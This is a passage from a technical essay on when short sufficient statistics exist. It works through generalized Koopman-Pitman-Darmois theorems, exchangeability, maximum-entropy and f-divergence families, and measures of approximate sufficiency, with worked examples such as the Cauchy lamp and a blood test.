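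A variable's column in the table of slopes depends on both the variable and its Markov blanket. To keep the r chosen columns unchanged, we therefore have to hold fixed the variables in B and their blankets. The argument doesn't cover any conditional density that contains one of these fixed variables, so the exceptions are the variables in B, their Markov blankets, and the children of the variables in those blankets.

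If no Markov blanket has more than k members, this allows roughly k²D exceptions. Wentworth's example is an electronic circuit in which every gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates. A gate's blanket then contains its two parents, its two children and each child's other parent, so k = 6 and there are fewer than 36D exceptions. In such a network with 10,000 variables, a summary of five numbers allows fewer than 180 exceptions, so more than 98 per cent of the variables must have the exponential form. A direct count gives a lower maximum of 75, because blankets overlap and each member of B adds at most 15 exceptions, including itself.

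### Networks without arrows

Some systems have no natural direction of influence. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar in brightness, but neither causes the other. A Markov random field represents such a system with plain links instead of arrows. As Triebel explains in *Machine Learning for Computer Vision*, any two variables without a link between them are independent given all the others. The Hammersley-Clifford theorem then makes the density a product of positive functions, one for each clique, which is a group of variables that all have links to one another. In a square grid where each pixel has links to the pixels beside, above and below it, the cliques are pairs of neighbours. A simple model of brightness, measured as a deviation from the average, is

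p(x | θ) = exp(−½Σxᵢ² − θ · Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²) / Z(θ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of neighbours and θ, which is zero or more, measures how strongly they resemble each other. The total squared difference between neighbours is sufficient for θ. It is a single number for an image of any size, even though every pixel is indirectly related to every other.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner give a formal version of generalized KPD that covers both Bayes nets and Markov random fields. In their version, the density is a product of positive factors, each of which involves θ and a small group of variables. The group is a variable and its parents in a Bayes net, and a clique in a Markov random field. They describe their proof as complete except for some regularity conditions.

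Both versions of the theorem define R as the product of the original factors in the exceptional region, which is slightly too strict. In a long chain of variables, for example, one variable in the middle might depend on θ in a complicated way while all the others contribute to a simple total. The total and the value of that one variable are then sufficient. But each conditional density p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, θ) must integrate to 1 for every value of xᵢ₋₁, so it includes a normalizing factor that can be a complicated function of xᵢ₋₁ and θ. In the full product, this factor cancels against part of the conditional density of xᵢ₋₁. At the border of the exceptional region, only one of these two densities keeps its original form, so the cancellation fails and leaves a term that does not fit the exponential form.

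The proof supports a weaker formula, in which R is any function of θ and the variables that occur in the exceptional factors. With the frozen variables at their reference values, the log-likelihood ratio has the exponential form. Letting them vary changes only the factors that contain them. In the circuit, the weaker formula adds at most 16 parents to each cluster of 15 variables, for a total of at most 155 variables when D = 5, which is below Wentworth's limit of 180.

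### Why the network must be sparse

One well-connected variable is enough to make the theorem empty. Suppose all the other variables in the network share a parent, such as the national interest rate in a model of 10,000 household budgets. The interest rate is then in every household's Markov blanket, and every household is one of its children. Whichever variable we choose for B, the exceptions include the whole network. The average number of links can still be very low, because the interest rate adds only one arrow per household.

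In a fully connected network, a short summary can exist without any variable having the exponential form. Suppose a total S has a Cauchy distribution centred at θ, and S is split at random into 10,000 parts, some of which may be negative, by a rule that does not involve θ. The sum of the parts is then sufficient for θ. But the likelihood is a Cauchy density evaluated at that sum, and Cauchy densities with an unknown centre do not form an exponential family. All 10,000 parts are therefore exceptions, even though the summary is a single number (D = 1).

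Wentworth argues that sparse networks are common because physical interactions are local, so distant things affect each other only through what lies between them. That is plausible for a complete description of a physical system, but the network is denser for an observer who sees only some of the variables. Suppose a clinic tests a patient every day, and each day's infection status depends only on the previous day's. A diagram that includes the infection status is a sparse chain. In a diagram that leaves it out, each test result depends on all the earlier ones, because they all help to predict whether the patient is still infected. Applying the theorem to the full chain does not help, because it would then describe summaries of data that the clinic does not have.

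### What the theorem takes for granted

Generalized KPD assumes that a summary of D numbers exists and derives the form of the distribution. In 2023, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this assumption is very strong and that making it is close to assuming the conclusion. Soares wanted an explanation of why such summaries exist so often and how to find them. For example, we can learn nearly everything that matters about the energy of a gas from a few thermometer readings.

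Wentworth had reasoned that if only a few unknowns matter, a small summary should exist. Soares pointed out that the size of θ doesn't determine the size of G, and Wentworth agreed that this was a serious gap in his argument. In the blood-test example from the previous section, the only unknown is the proportion of people who are infected, yet an exact summary must preserve every reading.

Soares is right about what the theorem cannot do, but "shallow" is too harsh, because it is far from obvious that a short summary of 10,000 interacting variables can exist only if nearly all of them share one mathematical form. The theorem can also be used to rule out short exact summaries, when thousands of variables in a sparse network clearly lack the exponential form. But generalized KPD cannot be used to show that a record of human choices, or anything else, does have a short summary.

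Another of Wentworth's results, the telephone theorem, concerns information that passes along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. Far enough along the chain, the information that remains about the first variable settles into a stable quantity. The theorem does not fill the gap, because it sets no limit on the size of this quantity and applies equally to a chain that passes on everything. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the post by Chan and colleagues, notes that people often take the quantity to be low-dimensional, as Wentworth himself sometimes has.

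Wentworth developed generalized KPD hoping to describe the concepts that many kinds of mind would share. Its relevance to that project is now unclear (private communication with Wentworth, reported in the appendix). "Summaries that people can understand" discusses the related conjecture that human concepts have a maximum-entropy form. More recently, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have taken a different approach to shared concepts, asking when the hidden variables in one agent's model must be functions of those in another's. Wentworth also expects generalized KPD to hold approximately when its assumptions hold approximately. "Summaries that lose a little" examines this claim.

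### Exchangeability

*KPD is a weak obstruction* objects to a different assumption, that independence is the right place to start. It starts from symmetry instead, and argues that a machine can have all the benefits of sufficient statistics without independence.

Observations are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent. For example, if you draw both balls from an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball, red then blue and blue then red each have probability 1/2. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but the first determines the second.

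The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that this difference nearly vanishes for endless sequences. If every finite part of an infinite sequence is exchangeable, the observations behave like independent draws from one distribution that is itself unknown:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ)

Here μ is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The urn has no such representation. Since two reds never occur, the probability of red would have to be zero in every possible distribution, but since two blues never occur, it would also have to be one.

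De Finetti's theorem makes the independence assumption in the KPD theorem look less arbitrary. A Bayesian who thinks the order of an unlimited stream of observations is irrelevant, a property called exchangeability, already treats the observations as independent given some θ. But θ may be an entire distribution of any shape, with no short description, so exchangeability alone does not guarantee a short summary.

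The essay makes its assumption about the summary T rather than the data. T must not change when the observations are reordered. Any such summary of n numbers is a function of their power sums, which are the count n, the sum Σxᵢ, the sum of squares Σxᵢ² and so on up to Σxᵢⁿ. Power sums are easy to update by addition. In the essay's example, the observations 3, 12, 4 and 9 have count 4, sum 28 and sum of squares 250. A second batch, 15, 4 and 8, has count 3, sum 27 and sum of squares 305. Adding the two lists gives count 7, sum 55 and sum of squares 555, which are the correct totals for all seven observations.

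Switching to power sums doesn't shorten the data much, because n observations still need n power sums. The essay gets its compression by assuming that inference depends only on the first m power sums, for some m smaller than n. In other words, it assumes that a short sufficient statistic exists. Symmetry justifies discarding only the order of the observations, which saves about 8,500 bits out of 64,000 for a thousand different 64-bit numbers.

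The lamp from the previous section is a good test because the order of its flashes doesn't matter. If one set of flashes lands at 2, 4 and 9 metres along the wall and another at 1, 6 and 8, both have count 3, sum 15 and sum of squares 101, so a machine that keeps only these totals cannot tell them apart. Yet the first set favours a lamp at 4 over a lamp at 7 by a factor of 10, and the second favours 7 over 4 by a factor of nearly 6. The next power sum, the sum of cubes, distinguishes the two sets, since it is 801 for the first and 729 for the second. But some longer records match on that total too and still support different conclusions, and no fixed number of power sums is enough for all records.

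The essay gives a second argument against independence. Proofs of the KPD theorem use independence to turn a product of probabilities into a sum, and the author notes that the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem can express nearly any distribution through sums. That theorem builds any continuous function of n variables from sums of functions of one variable. However, its standard form uses 2n + 1 such sums, more than the number of observations, and it does not show whether a few sums would be enough.

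Many kinds of data also lack the symmetry. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author gives the example of recognising a cat in a picture. Scrambling the pixels destroys the evidence of a cat, so a useful summary of an image has to depend on where each pixel is.

### Maximum entropy and f-divergences

We can also derive exponential families without assuming independence. Suppose we know the average values of quantities T₁(x), …, Tₖ(x), but not the distribution of x. The maximum-entropy rule, which Jaynes championed, is to choose the distribution with those averages that has the greatest entropy, −Σp(x) log p(x). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so following the rule means assuming as little as possible beyond the averages.

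To find the maximum, attach a multiplier λⱼ to each known average and a constant c to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any p(x) makes no difference, which gives

−log p(x) − 1 + c + λ · T(x) = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x | λ) = exp(λ · T(x)) / Z(λ)

This is an exponential family in which T is sufficient for λ. Since x can be an entire data set whose parts interact, the derivation applies to the pixel model above as well as to independent draws. Statistical physics uses the same mathematics. *Exponential Families of Probability Measures* (2011) matches sufficient statistics with large-scale totals, such as energy, and parameters with each total's paired quantity, such as temperature.

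The short summary is again an input, because we chose the list T before the derivation began. The result depends on the data only through T because nothing else appeared in the constraints. According to the essay, redundant entries in T drop out automatically because their multipliers go to zero. This can shorten a list that is too long, but it can't add a relevant quantity that we left out.

The essay goes on to replace entropy with a wider class of measures. An f-divergence compares a distribution p with a reference distribution q:

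D(p, q) = Σp(x) · f(q(x) / p(x))

where f is a convex function. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and minimising it against a uniform reference is the same as maximising entropy. Other choices of f lead to distributions of the form

p(x | λ) = q(x) · F(λ · T(x))

where F is a function that depends on f. This is a Fisher-Neyman factorisation, so T is sufficient for λ whatever F may be. If T is a sum over the observations and q treats them as independent, they remain independent only when F is the exponential function, because the exponential turns a sum into a product. Other choices of F tie all the observations together.

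The essay illustrates this with a sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, divided into cells of six atoms. Each atom is either carbon-12 or carbon-14, and weighing the sheet shows that an average cell contains 1.5 atoms of carbon-12. Starting from a reference in which the two isotopes are equally common, three choices of f give these predictions:

| Model | Cells with no carbon-12 | Cells with only carbon-12 |
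|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 17.8% | 0.02% |
| Power law (α = −1) | 40% | 0.40% |
| Bose-Einstein | 33.8% | 0.21% |

All three models match the measured average and give each atom a one-in-four chance of being carbon-12. They differ in how the isotopes cluster, which a more detailed measurement could settle. The average therefore does not determine the distribution, so choosing f is a substantive assumption about the process. A commenter on *KPD is a weak obstruction* raised this difficulty. People can often guess where sufficient statistics exist, but many other distributions have them too, and the commenter saw no property of real systems that would single out this class.

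The graphene example is also an easy case because each observation is 0 or 1. The square and all higher powers of such an observation equal the observation itself, so every power sum after the count n is the number of ones. That number is sufficient for any exchangeable model of the six atoms, and the KPD theorem doesn't rule out such a compact summary for data with two possible values.

Measurements on a continuous scale are a better test, and there dependence really can make a difference. Suppose a laboratory picks one instrument at random from a stock of varying quality and uses it for every reading. Given the instrument, the errors are independent and normal with the same unknown spread. For a suitable mix of instruments, each reading on its own has exactly the Cauchy distribution of the lamp's flashes, centred at θ. But the joint density of n readings is proportional to

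[1 + Σ(xᵢ − θ)²]^(−(n+1)/2)

Expanding the square shows that the sum and the sum of squares are sufficient for θ, for any number of readings. This model is not an exponential family. The readings 2, 4, 9 and the readings 1, 6, 8 now support the same conclusions about θ, although they favored opposite conclusions when the flashes were independent.

So the essay is right that bounded summaries do not require exponential families when the parts are not independent. The example does not contradict generalized KPD, because the shared instrument links every reading to every other, as in the fully connected network above. Its short summary also comes from an exponential family, because the readings are normal once the instrument is fixed, and the two totals are the usual ones for normal data.

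A power-law model from an f-divergence has the same shape, but with a fixed exponent. In the essay's family of α-divergences, the exponent is −2/(1 − α). With a flat reference distribution and these two totals, the density has a finite integral only if the exponent exceeds n/2 in absolute value. For α = 0 the exponent is −2, so the model can cover at most three readings. The exponent has to grow in absolute value as data arrive, so f has to change with the sample size. A machine can keep adding to its totals, but the f-divergence rule with a fixed f does not give it a model of an endless stream.

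### Changing what sufficiency means

Power laws also appear in a version of the KPD theorem that keeps independence but changes the definition of sufficiency. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem*, consider estimates that maximise something other than the ordinary likelihood, for example to reduce the influence of outliers. For a chosen substitute L(x, θ), they call T sufficient if any two samples with the same T have values of L that differ by an amount independent of θ. When L is the ordinary log-likelihood, this is Koopman's definition.

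Their main example is a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails:

p(x | μ, σ) = [2 / (√3 · πσ)] · [1 + (x − μ)² / (3σ²)]⁻²

This is not an exponential family, and an exact summary of independent draws needs the whole sample. Gayen and Kumar replace the log-likelihood with

L = −2 log [(1/n) · Σp(xᵢ)^(−1/2)] − 2 log ∫p(x)^(1/2) dx

Raising the density to the power −1/2 undoes the exponent −2 and leaves a quadratic in x. The average in the first term and the resulting estimates of μ and σ therefore depend on the data only through Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ². Gayen and Kumar show that, under this and related substitutes, the distributions with fixed-size summaries are power-law versions of the exponential families.

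The change can also make a summary longer. Suppose we run a series of trials, each with two coin tosses. The total number of heads is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it is not enough if we estimate the probability of heads by maximising the Cauchy-Schwarz likelihood, a substitute for the ordinary likelihood. That estimate is a root of a fifth-degree polynomial, and finding it requires at least two of the proportions of trials with no heads, one head and two heads.

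A summary that is sufficient in this sense preserves one estimate, but samples with the same summary can still have different posteriors. If the earlier readings 2, 4, 9 and 1, 6, 8 are treated as independent draws from the Student distribution with σ = 1, the substitute gives both samples the same estimates, because their totals are equal. The ordinary likelihood is 16 times higher at μ = 4 than at μ = 7 for the first sample, and 6.5 times higher at μ = 7 than at μ = 4 for the second. Someone who had kept only the two totals could compute the estimate but could not tell which of the two values each sample supported.

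## Summaries that lose a little

The KPD theorem concerns summaries that lose nothing. In Cook's account, Diaconis's second way around the paradox was to accept a summary that keeps nearly everything, which can be much shorter. A million flashes from the lamp have no exact summary shorter than the sorted list of their positions, but we can locate the lamp almost as precisely from three numbers as from the whole list.

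A summary is approximately sufficient if it loses only a small, measured amount of relevant information. There are several ways to measure the loss, and they can rank the same two summaries differently.

### Three measures of loss

The mutual information I(θ; X) is the average amount by which seeing the data X reduces uncertainty about θ, measured in bits. A summary T can't have more mutual information with θ than the data do, and the shortfall is one measure of what it loses. Hoffmann and Onnela (2022), in *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, explain that this shortfall has a direct meaning for a Bayesian:

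I(θ; X) − I(θ; T) = average of D(P(θ | X) ‖ P(θ | T))

Here D(P ‖ Q) = ΣP log(P/Q) is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. The lost mutual information is therefore the average relative entropy between the posterior from the full data and the posterior from the summary.

Summaries should be judged by how much they narrow the posterior on average, because the result for a single data set can be misleading. Hoffmann and Onnela simulated sets of four draws from a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown spread. In 30 per cent of the sets, the posterior was wider than the prior, even though it used an exactly sufficient statistic. Someone who chose summaries by how much they narrowed the posterior for one data set would sometimes reject that statistic.

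A second measure compares distributions of data instead of posteriors. Suppose someone keeps T, discards the data, and later generates an artificial data set from T. If T is the number of heads in ten tosses, placing that many heads at random among ten positions gives artificial tosses with the right distribution, whatever the bias of the coin. If T is not sufficient, no way of generating data from T gives the right distribution for every θ, and the relative entropy between the true and reconstructed distributions measures the error. *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Hayashi and Tan, 2016) uses this approach.

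The relative entropy D(true ‖ reconstructed), averaged over the prior, equals the lost mutual information when the artificial data are drawn from the distribution of X given T, also averaged over the prior. Hayashi and Tan put the two distributions in the opposite order, so their figure generally differs from the lost mutual information.

The third measure uses Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood:

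I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x | θ) / ∂θ)²]

Fisher information, I(θ), measures how well the data distinguish the parameter θ from nearby values. No unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/I(θ), a limit known as the Cramér-Rao bound. Yamaguchi and Nozawa (2023), in *On statistics which are almost sufficient from the viewpoint of the Fisher metrics*, call a summary almost sufficient if it keeps at least a fixed positive share of the Fisher information at every value of θ. For example, the first m of n coin tosses always keep m/n of the information.

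Three tosses are enough to make the measures disagree. The table compares two summaries of one binary digit each, using a uniform prior for the mutual information:

| Summary of three tosses | Mutual information kept | Fisher information kept, θ = 0.5 | Fisher information kept, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss only | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| Majority result | 68% | 75% | 4% |

The majority result is better on average, but it is nearly useless for a coin that rarely lands heads, because two heads in three tosses are then very rare. Yamaguchi and Nozawa prove that majority votes are never almost sufficient for three or more tosses, since the share of the information they keep falls to zero as the coin becomes more one-sided. Which summary is preferable depends on whether rare events matter to its user.

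Insisting on the worst case can also be too strict. Hoffmann and Onnela discuss an earlier test that compares two posteriors at the value of θ where their ratio is most extreme. Two normal posteriors with the same mean but slightly different variances differ by a factor that grows without limit in the tails, so the test rejects a summary because of values of θ that are very improbable under both posteriors.

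### Losing a bit without losing Fisher information

In 2005 Abram Kagan and Lawrence Shepp published an example of an insufficient statistic that keeps all the Fisher information. Pollard (2011), in *A note on insufficiency and the preservation of Fisher information*, gives a simpler version. A fair coin decides a sign z, either +1 or −1. A distance w comes from the density ½w²e^(−w) for positive w, and the reading is

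y = θ + zw

The full data are y and z, and the summary keeps only y. Suppose y is 5. If z is +1, θ must lie below 5, and its most likely value is 3. If z is −1, θ must lie above 5, and its most likely value is 7. We cannot tell from y alone which case holds. With a wide, flat prior, the sign of z adds exactly one bit of information about θ.

But the Fisher information is 1 with or without the sign. Fisher information measures how well the data distinguish θ from a very close value θ + t. The sign helps only when y falls between the two values, which happens with probability proportional to t³ because the density of w is close to zero near w = 0. Fisher information depends on effects of size t², so it does not reflect the loss.

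Yamaguchi and Nozawa restate a theorem that if every outcome has positive density at every θ, then a summary that keeps all the Fisher information at every θ is sufficient. The Kagan-Shepp model does not meet this condition, because some outcomes, such as a reading below θ with a positive sign, are impossible for some values of θ.

With many readings, the lost signs can be recovered. A million values of y locate θ to within about 0.001, while the nearest reading on either side is typically about 0.02 away. Every reading above the estimate then almost certainly has a positive sign, and every reading below it a negative one. Pollard roughly calculates that the remaining difference shrinks like exp(−Cn^(1/3)) for some constant C. So a summary can lose almost no information about θ from a large sample, even if it loses a whole bit from a single reading.

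### Why large samples compress

Something similar happens in most smooth models. Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood of n independent observations and θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate. The slope of ℓ is zero at θ̂, so near that point

ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½J(θ − θ̂)²

where J is minus the second derivative at θ̂. J grows in proportion to n, so the plausible values of θ lie within a distance of about 1/√n. The next term of the expansion is n times a cube of that distance, or about 1/√n, and it vanishes as data accumulate. The likelihood then has the shape of a bell curve, and θ̂ and J determine it. J itself is close to n times the Fisher information of one observation, so the estimate and the sample size are nearly enough on their own.

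This is asymptotic sufficiency, which Abraham Wald and Lucien Le Cam developed in the 1940s and 1950s. It does not require an exponential family. In Hayashi and Tan's version, one assumes a value for θ and uses it to reconstruct the data from the estimate θ̂. Even if the assumed value differs from the true one by a fixed multiple of 1/√n, the distribution of the reconstructed data approaches that of the original data as n grows.

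Keeping more derivatives of the log-likelihood makes a summary approach sufficiency faster as the sample size n grows. In *A remark on asymptotic sufficiency up to higher orders*, Suzuki (1980) summarizes the data by an estimate and the first k derivatives of the log-likelihood at that estimate. This summary is exactly sufficient for a slightly different set of distributions, whose distance from the true ones shrinks faster than n^(−(k−1)/2). The distance is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, and the result holds uniformly over any closed and bounded range of θ inside the set of possible values. The densities must be positive everywhere, have k + 2 continuous derivatives with respect to θ, and satisfy conditions on their averages.

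### The lamp revisited

For a single flash of the lamp, whose position x has a Cauchy distribution, the slope of the log-likelihood is 2(x − θ) / [1 + (x − θ)²], and its average square is

(4/π) ∫ u² / (1 + u²)³ du = 1/2

Each flash therefore carries Fisher information of 1/2, and the Cramér-Rao bound for n flashes is 2/n. The average of the flashes never gets near this bound, but the median comes fairly close. In a large sample, the variance of a median is 1/(4np²), where p is the density at the centre. Here p = 1/π, so the variance is π²/(4n), or about 2.47/n. The median's efficiency is 2/2.47, or 81 per cent.

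The maximum likelihood estimate reaches the bound as n grows. With 1,000 flashes, its standard error is about 4.5 centimetres, compared with 5.0 for the median. Using the median is like losing 19% of the flashes, whether there are 1,000 or a million.

The loss from the maximum likelihood estimate, by contrast, levels off as the sample grows. Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, introduced a number that measures how far a one-parameter family is from being exponential. Exponential families have zero curvature, like straight lines through the space of all distributions, and Efron showed that families with small curvature share their good properties. For the lamp, the squared curvature is 2.5 for one flash and 2.5/n for n flashes. Efron also connects this quantity to the theory of second-order efficiency, where the one-flash value gives the information lost. The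 maximum likelihood estimate from a large sample loses about as much information as 2.5 flashes contain, whether there are a thousand flashes or a million.

Finding this estimate normally means searching through all the flashes, but a machine with little memory can come close. It stores the first 1,000 flashes and records their median m. For each of these flashes, and for each later one, it adds the slope at m to a running total:

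S = Σ 2(xᵢ − m) / [1 + (xᵢ − m)²]

The machine then discards the flash, since it needs only m, S and n. It estimates the lamp's position as m + 2S/n. After a million flashes, m is typically wrong by about 5 centimetres. The correction 2S/n removes all but about 0.03 millimetres of this error. That remainder is negligible beside the random error of 1.4 millimetres that even the best estimate has.

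### Counting bits

How many digits each of these quantities needs also depends on how much loss is acceptable. If an observation has d + 1 possible outcomes, its distribution has d free parameters. The counts of the outcomes are sufficient, and the number of possible tables of counts from n observations grows like n^d, so storing the exact table takes about d log₂ n bits.

Hayashi and Tan prove that, for a model with d parameters and n observations, an approximate summary needs only about (d/2) log n bits, half as many as an exact one. After a million observations, an estimated probability is uncertain by about 0.001, so the fourth, fifth and sixth decimal places of an observed frequency are mostly noise. Rounding the estimates to a grid with a spacing of about 1/√n is therefore enough.

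For d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the formulas give 199 bits for the exact summary and 100 bits for the approximate one. These formulas leave out constants that do not grow with n. A direct count of the possible tables gives 178 bits for the exact summary. The raw list of a million outcomes takes about 3.5 million bits, so nearly all of the saving here comes from exact compression.

For any family that meets their smoothness conditions, including families that are not exponential, Hayashi and Tan construct summaries of about (d/2) log n bits whose total variation error tends to zero. When error is measured by relative entropy, they prove that it tends to zero only for exponential families. For other smooth families, their method can leave an error of up to d/2.

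Accepting a larger error does not make the summary much smaller. If the number of bits stays below (d/2) log n by any fixed fraction, the total variation error approaches its maximum as n grows, where the reconstructed data would have nothing in common with the real data. Even an approximate summary therefore has to grow with the number of unknowns.

Hayashi and Tan ask how small a summary can be for large n. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, instead puts a price on memory. It chooses the summary T, possibly with some randomness, that minimises

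I(T; X) − β · I(T; θ)

The first term is the information T keeps about the data, and the second is the part of it that concerns θ. The number β sets how many bits of storage one relevant bit is worth. If β is 1 or less, the best choice is to store nothing, because T can never contain more information about θ than about the data. As β grows, the best summary approaches a sufficient statistic.

The three coin tosses show the trade-off. With a uniform prior, the number of heads takes 2 bits to store and contains 0.63 bits about the coin. The majority result takes 1 bit and contains 0.43. Among these two and an empty summary, storing nothing is best for β below 2.3, the majority for β between 2.3 and 5, and the full count for β above 5. The second bit of storage costs as much as the first but brings less than half as much relevant information. (Researchers have also trained reward models with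 a bottleneck, as "Learned summaries in reward models and their failure under optimisation" describes.)

Losing information can make an answer more accurate. Approximate Bayesian computation is a method for models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. It simulates data sets from many values of θ and keeps the values whose simulated summaries are close to the summary of the real data. Close matches become rarer as the summary gets longer. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* reports that, with optimal tuning, the mean squared error after N simulations shrinks like N^(−4/(q+4)) for a summary of q numbers. Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as many simulations when q is 1, and 11 times as many when q is 10. When computing time is limited, one good number may give a more accurate answer than ten that contain slightly more information.

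### Is the KPD theorem stable?

Wentworth believes that approximate summaries, like exact ones, require something like an exponential family. This matters because approximate summaries are much easier to find. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* describes its proofs as "smooth", meaning that small violations of the assumptions should cause only small violations of the conclusions. A world with an approximate short summary should then have approximately exponential-family form, with a few exceptions. The post gives no proof of this.

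Near the true value of θ, the Gaussian limit supports the claim. Multiplying out the quadratic approximation gives

−½J(θ − θ̂)² = θ · Jθ̂ − (θ²/2) · J + a term without θ

The data and the parameter appear together in two products, as in an exponential family with the totals Jθ̂ and J. So for a large sample from any smooth model, the likelihood has nearly the exponential-family form for parameter values within a few multiples of 1/√n of the estimate.

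Barndorff-Nielsen and Jupp (1989), in *Approximating Exponential Models*, study exponential families that match a given model closely around one value of its parameter. One of their examples comes from the decay of lambda particles, where the cosine x of an angle has density ½(1 − ωx) between −1 and 1. This is not an exponential family. But

log(1 − ωx) = −ωx − ω²x²/2 − …

so for ω near zero, a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1 is a good substitute, with x and x² as its statistics. At ω = 0.1 and x = 1, the first two terms give −0.1050, and the true value is −0.1054. At ω = 0.9 they give −1.31, and the true value is −2.30. Barndorff-Nielsen and Jupp remarked that all the work on such approximations so far, including their own, was local, although the global question seemed to them at least as important.

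Read literally, the claim fails globally. The KPD theorem is about how many numbers a smooth summary needs, and that count becomes meaningless once any error is acceptable, because the digit-packing trick then works. We round the measurements, pack their digits into one number and replace each jump with a steep, smooth slope in a zone so thin that measurements almost never fall there. The resulting number is a differentiable function of the measurements. With fine enough rounding, it loses almost no information about θ for any family with well-behaved continuous densities, exponential or not. An approximate theorem would therefore have to limit how steeply the summary can vary, or count bits instead of numbers.

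Counting bits is not enough to make the claim true. If the lamp stands somewhere along a known stretch of wall, its flashes meet Hayashi and Tan's conditions, so a summary of about half of log n bits is nearly sufficient for its position after n flashes. More flashes improve the summary, but they don't change the distribution of a single flash, so they bring it no closer to an exponential family.

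The likelihood only has to be right where the posterior has some weight. After a million flashes, a summary can be badly wrong about how much worse a lamp position two metres away fits the data, because that position has already been ruled out. Exact sufficiency requires the right likelihood ratio even there, and the proof of the KPD theorem uses that requirement. Other steps in the proof magnify small errors. One compares slopes, and two functions can be close everywhere but have very different slopes. Another divides by a determinant, which may be nonzero but tiny.

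A weaker version of the claim holds for the lamp if we allow more terms. Suppose the lamp is within one metre of the origin. Then log[1 + (x − θ)²] equals a function of x plus a series of products cₖ(x)Tₖ(θ), where Tₖ is a polynomial of degree k. The products shrink by a factor of about 2.4 or more with each step. Keeping the first 20 gives an exponential form with 20 running totals, and the error in the log-likelihood of a million flashes is at most 0.003 anywhere in that range. The number of terms needed for this accuracy depends on the range, and may be about 18,000 if the lamp can be anywhere within a kilometre of the origin.

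This approximation exists because the Cauchy density is smooth in θ, and it is constructed without using a short summary. It has to be accurate to about three parts in a billion for each flash, because the errors can add up. If the log-likelihood of each flash were off by a thousandth, always in the same direction, the total error over a million flashes would be 1,000. So a family can be close to exponential for each observation and still not have a good summary of the exponential kind for a large sample.

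The nearest thing to a quantitative theorem is Yamaguchi and Nozawa's. They prove that a summary T keeps at least a share δ² of the Fisher information everywhere exactly when the density splits into

p(x | θ) = s(T(x), θ) · t(x, θ)

where log t varies with θ at no more than √(1 − δ²) times the rate of the full log-likelihood, in a root-mean-square sense. This is an approximate Fisher-Neyman factorisation. A summary that keeps 99 per cent of the Fisher information can leave a factor t that varies at a tenth of the full rate, and one that keeps 81 per cent can leave a factor that varies at 44 per cent of it. But the exact factorisation was only the first step towards the exponential form, and their theorem goes no further than that step.

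We found no theorem that uses a summary's loss to bound how far the distribution can be from an exponential family, either for independent draws or for sparse networks, though one may exist. Such a theorem would have to limit how steep the summary can be and require the loss to shrink as the sample grows, because otherwise the examples above would be counterexamples. Wentworth's claim is a conjecture that is well supported near the true parameter but, as stated, false when applied to the whole parameter range.

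### Where the Gaussian picture fails

With little data, the likelihood may look nothing like a bell curve. If the lamp's only two flashes land at −5 and 5, the average and the median are both 0. The most likely positions are about −4.9 and 4.9, each nearly seven times as likely as 0. A bell curve centred on 0 would peak at the least likely position between the two flashes.

How many observations count as few depends on the model. Ghosh (2026) notes that in mixtures and other models with hidden variables, samples of realistic size can depart systematically from what Fisher information predicts, and develops a correction based on curvature. The blood test is an extreme case. Suppose nobody is infected, so the true proportion w is zero. The Fisher information at w = 0 is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100 per reading. If the Gaussian approximation held, a thousand readings would typically favour w = 0 over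 w = 0.002 by a factor of about ten million. The actual factor is typically about 1.6. Nearly all of the Fisher information comes from readings around 6, but a healthy person has only about one chance in a billion of producing a reading that high, so a thousand healthy people will almost certainly not produce one.

The approximation also fails in irregular models, however large the sample. In the blood test, w cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero the likelihood forms at most half of a bell curve. For uniform data on (0, θ), the likelihood peaks when θ equals the largest measurement and is zero for any smaller θ, and the plausible range of θ shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. (That model still has a short exact summary, the largest measurement.) In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so the likelihood of the weights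 has many equal peaks, and a single estimate with a curvature cannot represent them all.

Finally, the argument assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed while data accumulate. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 what can happen otherwise. Suppose a laboratory measures each of n samples twice, with normal errors of variance σ². Every sample has its own unknown true value, so n samples bring n + 1 unknowns. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two measurements of sample i, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is

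Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (4n)

The average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² is 2σ², so the estimate settles at σ²/2, half the true value, and measuring more samples doesn't correct it. When each sample's true value is set to its best estimate, the likelihood has a sharp peak near σ²/2. Someone who treated that peak as a bell curve would become more certain of the wrong answer as the number of samples grew. Dividing the total Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² by 2n still estimates σ² correctly. But a full summary of the data must also include information about each sample's true value, so it grows as fast as the number of samples.

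## Summaries for making decisions

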